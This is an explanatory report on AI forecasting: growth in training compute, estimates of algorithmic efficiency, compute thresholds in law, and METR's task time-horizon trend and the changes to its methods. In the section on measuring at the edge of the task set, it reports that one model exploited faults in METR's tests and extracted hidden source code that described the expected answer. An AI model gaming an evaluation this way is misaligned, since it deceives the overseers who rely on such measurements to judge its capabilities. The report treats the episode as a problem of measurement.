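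Part of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs, which have a foreseeable limit. The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI argues that runs beyond about nine months are uneconomic. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. If compute is growing by a factor of 5 a year, its growth would then slow to a factor of about 3.6, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

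### Compute needed for the same result

Algorithmic efficiency is measured by how much less compute newer methods need to match an older result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) reimplemented open-source image classifiers and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. The annual rate was more than twice as high for translation, where the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a leading 2014 model, a 3.9-fold reduction each year.

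Anson Ho and colleagues took a statistical approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Instead of retraining old models, they collected published results for 231 of them on three standard texts. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula with two terms that shrink over calendar time:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y_0)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y_0))

Y is the year of publication and Y_0 a reference year. The fits usually left out the irreducible loss because the data were not enough to determine it. For a fixed amount of data, the second term falls by a factor of e^b each year, and developers could get the same fall by training on e^(b/β) times more data. Better methods are therefore equivalent to a growth rate of b/β in data and, by the same argument, a/α in parameters. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the equivalent growth rate in compute is a/α + b/β.

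This fit produced the halving time of about 8 months, an efficiency gain of close to 3 times a year. The published version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or gains of about 64 to 1.5 times a year. The preprint's interval was much narrower.

The often-quoted gain of 22,000 times comes from extrapolating this rate from 2014, the year of the earliest model with known compute, to 2023. The largest gain between any two models in the data is less than 10,000 times. Ho and colleagues warn that some improvements stop mattering at larger scales, while others appear only at those scales.

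Their preferred formula also uses the same exponents for every architecture, so each year's progress has to multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale. Versions in which the exponents change over time fitted almost as well, so the data could not show whether newer methods had lowered the curve or made it steeper.

### Developers choose their compute

A regression on published models also suffers from selection bias. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers differ in skill within any one year and choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

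If developers with better methods also train on more data, the regression attributes all of the resulting improvement in loss to data, so it overestimates β and underestimates progress b/β. If developers with better methods use less data because their models are already ahead, the errors are reversed. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the sign of the error depends only on the correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the amount of data it uses. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and one of −0.5 raised it to 93%. These estimates depend on how much the quality of methods is assumed to vary.

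Nobody knows the sign of the real correlation, but estimates of β offer a clue. Experiments that keep the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues obtained about 0.04. The ratio suggests that they overstated progress ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute their low value to the scale of the models in their data.

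The ninefold figure cannot be applied directly. It refers to the growth rate, so if it held for parameters as well as data, the total gain would shrink from 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. But Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from the LSTM to a current transformer in very small models. They interpret the correction as reducing estimated progress by about a factor of ten, which would leave a total gain of roughly 2,000. Whitfill's argument is a good reason to widen the error bars and prefer controlled experiments, but it does not provide a corrected rate.

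### Dependence on the reference method

In controlled experiments, the transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's, so the size of its advantage depends on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows as C^0.39.

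If the transformer's training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, its efficiency gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.73, a year, even with no inventions after the transformer. If the LSTM's compute grows at that rate instead, and the transformer gets only enough compute to match the LSTM's performance, the gain grows by a factor of 1.48 a year. Gundlach and colleagues report a figure between these, about 63% a year, for a series of increasingly large sparse transformers measured against LSTMs.

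They then measured the same models against dense transformers. They treated the benefit of sparsity as a constant factor of 2, so its growth rate was 0%. If the benefit rises with scale, as Krajewski and colleagues concluded, the rate is slightly above zero. An increase in the benefit from 20 times at 10^20 FLOP to 40 times at 10^25 would add about 9% a year. The apparent rate of progress still ranges from slow to very fast, depending on the reference.

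A forecaster who continues the faster trend can count the same improvement twice. A transformer whose compute grows 4.1 times a year lowers its reducible loss by a factor of 4.1^0.093, or about 12% a year. In LSTM terms, the same progress is 7.1 times a year (4.1 from compute multiplied by 1.73 from efficiency), and the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 gives the same 12%. If the forecaster applies the transformer's exponent to the 7.1 instead, the loss appears to fall 17% a year. Over five years, the reducible loss falls 48% by the correct calculation and 60% by the mistaken one.

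The efficiency trend also depends on growth in compute. If training budgets only doubled each year, the efficiency gain over LSTMs would grow about 31% a year, and if budgets stopped growing, the gain would stop growing too. A forecast in which compute growth slows but efficiency still triples each year assumes that new inventions will make up the difference. Ho and colleagues found one marked acceleration, at the start of 2017, which fits a single architecture with a steeper scaling curve followed by rapid scaling, although their data from before then are sparse.

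Better algorithms may have helped small developers much less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over the decade may have made training only about 20 times more efficient at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360 times at 2023 budgets. Hardware performance that doubles every two years, the pace of Moore's law, improves 32 times in ten years, which is more than the estimated algorithmic gain at 10^16 FLOP.

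Two estimates from December 2025 were well above a factor of 3 a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of about 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated a factor of 16 to 60.

Estimated rates of algorithmic progress depend on whether they include post-training. Fits to pretraining loss exclude it, but Epoch AI estimated that reasoning methods reduced required compute about tenfold. Combined with a steady threefold annual reduction, one such step would cut required compute 30-fold in a year. That rate would continue only if a comparable invention came every year.

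### Better data or better models

Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training text. Ho and colleagues could not separate better text from better algorithms, because their formula attributes any fall in the data requirement to the passage of time. Gundlach and colleagues kept the data fixed in their experiments and relied on other studies for the effect of data. One team claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its new collection of web text, but most older web collections in that comparison were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency.

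Gundlach and colleagues also cite a September 2026 experiment whose organisers concluded that pretraining gains have come mostly from data. The organisers trained models using different combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one text would have favoured models trained on similar text. Over the period, better data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and better model recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

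Multiplied together, these gains would be 44-fold. Changing data and models at the same time gave only about a 1.57-fold gain a year, or 15-fold in six years. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when they combined separate improvements to the model. Because the gains don't fully multiply, any division of credit between data and models is approximate.

The experiment's small scale also favoured data. Small models have little capacity, so they gain a lot when developers filter out poor text, whereas large models need far more text and can absorb some of lower quality. Many improvements to models, such as those that keep very long runs stable, help little at 10^19 FLOP but are essential at 10^26. The experiment is reasonable evidence that better data mattered more than better recipes for small models after 2019. It did not test the change from LSTMs to transformers or measure gains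 from reinforcement learning.

The distinction affects forecasts because the supply of text is finite. Better filtering can raise the quality of existing web text only up to a point, after which developers would depend on new sources or model-generated text.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer can calculate it before release. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce the risks. The provider can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

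California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers of frontier models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

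Both laws count compute used for reinforcement learning. SB 53 explicitly includes it, adding the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run. Article 51 of the AI Act doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but Recital 111 explains that "cumulative" compute includes all activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning fits that description. A model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and the same amount of RL would therefore exceed California's threshold, although neither stage would do so alone.

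The recital counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while SB 53's list does not mention synthetic data. Neither text specifies whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data. Epoch AI raises the same question about its own estimates.

Neither law counts inference compute, apart from the attempts a model generates during training. A model has the same legal status whether it answers once or makes 10,000 attempts per problem, even though extra inference can substitute for a larger model on many tasks. Reasoning methods can also let a model trained with less compute match a larger one. If a model needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP before these methods, Epoch AI's rough figures imply that one with a tenth of the pretraining compute and the same small amount of post-training could match it with about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's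 threshold.

Efficiency gains also change what a fixed compute threshold covers. If required compute halves every eight months, a result that first took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 a little over two years later. Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models above both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projects how many models will exceed various thresholds up to 2030. Its projections depend on investment in the largest run, the number of models released each year and how many of them come close to the largest in compute. Its counts cover only notable models with published or estimable compute, so for thresholds far below the frontier the true number could easily be four times higher.

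## Trends in capability before and after reasoning models, 2023 to 2026

Forecasters extend trends in what models can do, as well as in training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The best known capability trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially over time. Growth stayed exponential after reasoning models arrived, but METR had to re-estimate the rate, and by May 2026 its tasks were too easy to measure the strongest models.

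### How METR fits a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to measure time horizons. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Professionals with an average of five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

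Each model then tried every task about eight times, and a program scored each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon completes about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

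The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and a model may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. It also averages over tasks that vary widely in how hard they are for the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third.

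In a second fit, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on this chart means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all the horizons together, so the researchers trust the slope more than any single horizon.

### Several doubling times from one chart

In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months. A later version, which adds OpenAI's o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. An exponential curve fitted the original data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But o3 was clearly above the exponential trend, and Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. They put little confidence in the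 faster rate because they had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025.

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, and measured 14 models again. The doubling time then depended heavily on which models the fit included:

| Models in the fit | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
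| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the new fit instead of retesting them. These models anchor the early end of the line.

The other rows compare sets of models that mostly overlap but are not identical. But the new tasks changed the growth rate even between the same two models. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the original tasks, from 5.4 to 289 minutes, and 91-fold on the expanded tasks, from 3.5 to 320 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 had a larger effect, more than halving the doubling time.

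In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted curves of success rate against task length. Its program had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A very strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and gives a longer horizon. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

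Most later estimates of the doubling time are about four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives that figure, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have published similar ones. Four months is about 122 days, close to METR's January figure for models since 2023.

The statistical treatment of human times affects the doubling time much less than it affects the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the fit with uncertain human times in place of exact ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by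 a factor of 2.3. The analyst could not test whether METR had assigned its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

### A twelve-month forecast

To see how much the choice of fit matters, take Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and the horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours) that METR gave it in January 2026. With a doubling time of T days, its horizon a year later is

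5.3 × 2^(365 / T) hours

| Fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 18 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The slowest and fastest forecasts differ by a factor of five after one year. The 207-day rate reaches a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work, in September 2028, and the 89-day rate reaches it in February 2027. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, but an error there would change all four forecasts by the same proportion.

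The first results after the January fit favoured the faster rates. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. A 207-day doubling time predicted a horizon of about 7 hours by then, and an 89-day doubling time predicted about 9, but METR measured 12. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert lists at 16 hours or more. By then the 207-day doubling time predicted 9 hours and the 89-day one 19. Each measurement has a wide margin of error, but both models were well above the 2025 trend.

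Measurements on the 228 tasks cannot show which of the four forecasts for November 2026 is most accurate. All four are above 16 hours, and METR has warned since May that measurements above that length "are unreliable with our current task suite".

### Measuring at the edge of the task set

METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails enough of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. No task takes longer than 30 hours. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even the expanded set as "now nearly saturated".

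When a model passes most of the tasks, its estimated time horizon depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the fitted curve. METR showed this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. Although this change could only make the model look better, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The curve assigns almost no probability to failures on very easy tasks, so even a few of them flatten it, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

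A few tasks also had a large effect. When METR left out the 15% of tasks whose descriptions are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably inflate the longest horizons, because the longest estimates tend to be overestimates. METR's rough correction would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

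Cheating became a separate problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the cheating.

In November 2026, METR published a broader assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It describes these capabilities as improving rapidly but also harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Models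 also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. So the exponential trend has lasted best on tasks that a program can check, which are also the tasks that suit reinforcement learning.

### Epoch AI's index and the cyber trend

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks so that it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. It estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using a statistical model in which the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. METR's curve has the same structure, with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of the human time as difficulty. Linear growth in Epoch AI's index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in METR's horizon. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while Epoch AI infers it from how well the models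 do.

The index has an advantage in measuring the most capable models, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. But its points have no everyday meaning, so readers cannot tell from a forecast of 15 more points which jobs a model could do.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This implies a rate of about 8 points a year before then. Both the index and METR's series kept the same functional form throughout but grew faster from some point in 2024.

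The UK AI Security Institute found a similar change in cybersecurity. It tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete, measured by the time humans need for them. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over one year, the length would grow 2.8 times at the original rate and 5.9 times at the revised rate. Newer models then exceeded the revised trend as well. The cyber trend makes it less likely that METR's faster rate was due only to its choice of tasks, though both organisations favour tasks with a clear, checkable result.

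### Reasoning models as the cause

The break in April 2024 came about five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so reasoning models cannot have caused it. They would otherwise be the obvious explanation, and a large effect is plausible because Epoch AI had earlier estimated that reasoning methods were equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

An estimated break in April 2024 could still reflect the arrival of reasoning models that September. Analysts usually locate such a break by fitting two straight lines that meet. If reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores as well as faster growth afterwards, the later line starts higher and, extended backwards, meets the earlier line before the date of the jump. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of about 3 points in September 2024 would put the meeting point in April. Estimates of a break also have a margin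 of error, because leading models appear only every few months.

In 2026 OpenAI published a chart of pretraining losses for its models. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI concedes that it used little held-out text, and a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also have affected the numbers.

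If Mowshowitz is right, the loss data also help explain why the break came so early. OpenAI's models improved between GPT-4 and o1 with little change in pretraining loss, so better post-training was already raising scores before anyone released a reasoning model. The break could mark when developers as a whole moved their effort to post-training, with o1 as the most visible product of that shift.

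*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 benchmarks on which models had to answer without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). GPT-5.5 reached a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon, the length of task that frontier models complete half the time, has doubled only about once a year since 2019. METR's horizon, for agents that reason and use tools over many steps, doubled every seven months over a similar period. The gap suggests that much of the growth depends on working through intermediate steps. However, the two measures use different tasks, and growth rates averaged since 2019 cannot show whether the gap widened in 2024.

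More reinforcement learning did not bring sudden leaps, but it seems to have raised the rate of progress by about half, spread over many releases. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt calculated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, but METR's first figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 18 minutes.

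Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

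Leading models crossed that flat stretch just as reasoning models appeared. On METR's expanded tasks, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, so the horizon doubled about every 80 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, beyond the flat stretch, it doubled about every 113 days. That is still much faster than every 207 days, so the scale can explain some of the 89-day rate but not the whole acceleration.

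Reasoning and the reinforcement learning behind it are the most likely main cause of the faster growth in 2024 and 2025, but the evidence does not separate their effect from that of other improvements in post-training, which began earlier and continued during that period.

### Signs of a second acceleration

Whether growth sped up again after 2025 is more disputed. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that the data showed no further acceleration. Epoch AI's index supports his claim. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI puts growth at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster.

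METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic after examining the company's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that already included the arrival of reasoning models. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

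The two findings cover different models. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one can argue for a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its index may overstate real improvement because it covers easily verified tasks, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some of the progress in 2026 may also come from better pretraining, since Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

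### Reliability and real work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, objects that succeeding half the time is too low a bar. When Kwa and colleagues raised the bar to 80%, horizons became four to six times shorter, but the doubling time was nearly the same, at 204 days instead of 207.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider for newer models. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, though METR suspects the assumed curve exaggerates the difference. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any faulty ones. Nobody has therefore measured the trend at the reliability much paid work requires.

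Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a related problem in which people share the chart as evidence that models will soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers. METR's own results give reasons for caution. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, such as those without clear feedback, although performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at a similar rate. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's software, so a horizon measured against newcomers is much longer than one measured against experts who know the project. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the main authors wrote that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

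In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and found that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. He writes that the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that models can complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

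OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. A rough calculation from these four numbers using METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the benchmark trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success declined more gradually with task length in October than in March.

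The 80% estimates are weak because they extrapolate well below the shortest tasks in the data. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Still, the calculation shows how both sides can be right about growth, since Naam's figures are for 80% and METR's headline figure is for 50%. The levels also differ greatly. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research in October was a little over two hours, about a seventh of the 16 hours that METR's tasks gave for Mythos Preview in the spring.

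## How long each re-measurement took, and why

For each of the three changes of method, researchers published the first scaling law one to three years after the method's first strong result. Later studies corrected two of those laws, and researchers still disagree about the third. The table lists both intervals in months, measured between publication dates.

| Change | First strong result | First published law | Lag | Correction | Further lag |
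|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks to transformers | Transformer, June 2017 | Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | 31 | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, March 2022 | 26 |
| The same change, matched against LSTMs on text | Transformer, June 2017 | Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025 | 101 | None so far | |
| Dense to sparse models | Switch Transformer, January 2021 | Clark and colleagues, February 2022 | 13 | Krajewski and colleagues, February 2024 | 24 |
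| Pretraining to reinforcement learning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Tan and colleagues; Khatri and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 12 to 13 | Still arriving in October 2026 | 12 to 13 so far |

### How the choice of dates moves the figures

The 31 months are counted from the original transformer, a translation model. Counting from the first GPT, a transformer trained to predict text and released in June 2018, gives 19 months. The 101 months become 48 if speech data counts, because Droppo and Elibol published their matched comparison of LSTMs and transformers in June 2021.

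The lag for sparse models depends even more on the choice of starting paper. It would be 61 months counting from January 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues placed experts between LSTM layers, and 20 months counting from June 2020, when Google's GShard, a sparse transformer for translation, appeared.

OpenAI published o1's scores but not its training recipe. DeepSeek described a recipe in its R1 paper in January 2025, and the first laws for language models followed 8 or 9 months later. Jones had already published a law for AlphaZero, which plays board games, in 2021. On inference compute, Brown and colleagues had published their power law for repeated attempts before o1-preview came out, because they could use existing models.

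The time to a first law seems to have fallen, from 31 months to 13 and then to 12 or 13. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, since three different numbers would fall in descending order by chance one time in six. The steady decline also depends on the starting points. Counting from the first GPT and GShard gives 19, 20 and 12 to 13 months, and counting from the sparse layers of 2017 gives 31, 61 and 12 to 13.

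The times to correction are also biased, because slow corrections to recent laws have not had time to appear. By October 2026, the longest lag anyone could have observed for reinforcement learning was 25 months, whereas the transformer was more than nine years old.

### What the measurements cost

The studies differ enormously in cost, and the most delayed ones were among the cheapest.

| Study | Training runs | Compute |
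|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Networks in four fields | About 438,000 GPU-hours (50 years) |
| Clark and colleagues, 2022 | 168 models | About 3 × 10^22 FLOP for the 28 largest |
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022 | Over 400 models | Up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP per run in the fixed-budget experiment |
| Krajewski and colleagues, 2024 | Over 100 | Up to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per run |
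| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Three model families | 576 GPU-hours for the final experiments |
| Khatri and colleagues, 2025 | Reinforcement learning on language models | Over 400,000 GPU-hours |

The compute figure for Clark and colleagues is a rough estimate that assumes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. A hundred runs at the largest size Krajewski and colleagues used would take less than a tenth of that amount, so the correction probably took much less compute than the original law. Besiroglu and colleagues found the error in the Chinchilla fit by reading results from a chart published about two years earlier.

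Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. That time excludes earlier trials, but a university group could have afforded the runs years before. The delay more likely happened because few people had a reason to study LSTMs at scale by 2020. Developers had already moved to transformers, and knowing the exact size of the transformer's advantage would not have changed that decision. The size matters to forecasters, who use the comparison to estimate how fast algorithms improve.

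Compute better explains how long re-measurement took in reinforcement learning, partly because the results there are noisy. To tune the learning rate and batch size, Zheng and colleagues first tried seven values of each in every game, with four model sizes and seven compute budgets. That makes 1,372 combinations per game before any repeats. Luck often makes the wrong setting look best, so they repeated runs with different random seeds. They then resampled the results 1,000 times and fitted their law to all the settings that came out best, instead of just one.

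Reinforcement learning is also harder to measure in language models. Forethought points out that it comes last, after choices about data and pretraining that can each affect the result. It is probably most valuable for improving performance on tasks unlike those in training, and nobody has proposed a clear public measure of that. A team could therefore do all the necessary runs and still measure the wrong thing.

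### Assumptions that nobody varied

Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models for 250,000 steps, with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens in each step. Clark and colleagues also used 250,000 steps, with 256 passages of 2,048 tokens. Both schedules come to 131 billion tokens per model.

A fit cannot detect the effect of a variable that has the same value in every run, because the constant terms absorb it. The corrected Chinchilla formula shows how this works. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 130 billion tokens, it gives

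1.817 + 0.072 + 0.178 = 2.067

The three terms are the irreducible loss, the loss due to limited size and the loss due to limited data. If every run used 130 billion tokens, a researcher could measure only the sum of the irreducible and data terms, 1.995, and would mistake it for the irreducible loss. The fitted law would then predict a loss of 2.067 for this model at any training length. But with ten times as many tokens, the data term falls to 0.077 and the loss to 1.966.

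Clark and colleagues tested their law on models held out of the fit and found small errors. This test would not expose the mistake, because the held-out models were also trained on 130 billion tokens. The researchers examined training length in an appendix, but the main law had no variable for it.

A month after the sparse law was published, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* noted that the law's fixed token count might understate the benefit of sparse models. Nineteen of the paper's 22 authors had also worked on the sparse law. The delay came from testing this suspicion, which took another 23 months, until Krajewski and colleagues published a law with training length as a variable.

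Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that two formulas in the first transformer law contradicted each other at large scale. Their allocation rule increased training tokens only as compute to the power 0.27, so their data law implied that the loss would eventually fall as compute to the power −0.03, whereas their compute law had an exponent of −0.05. The two predictions crossed at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

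They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point, and conjectured that it might mark the best performance a transformer could reach on text. The 2022 allocation rule offers a simpler explanation, which is that the contradiction came mostly from training on too few tokens. If tokens grow as compute to the power 0.51, the 2020 data law gives an exponent of 0.095 × 0.51, or 0.048, which nearly matches the compute law's 0.050.

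A correction can keep an assumption from the work it corrects. Krajewski and colleagues varied training length and expert size but gave nearly all their sparse models 64 times as many feed-forward parameters as a dense model. They lacked the compute to vary that number fully, so they used the one Clark and colleagues had recommended. A year later, Ludziejewski and colleagues made the number of experts a variable.

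### Improvements that look small in small tests

Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, roughly as C^0.39, a small test shows only a fraction of it.

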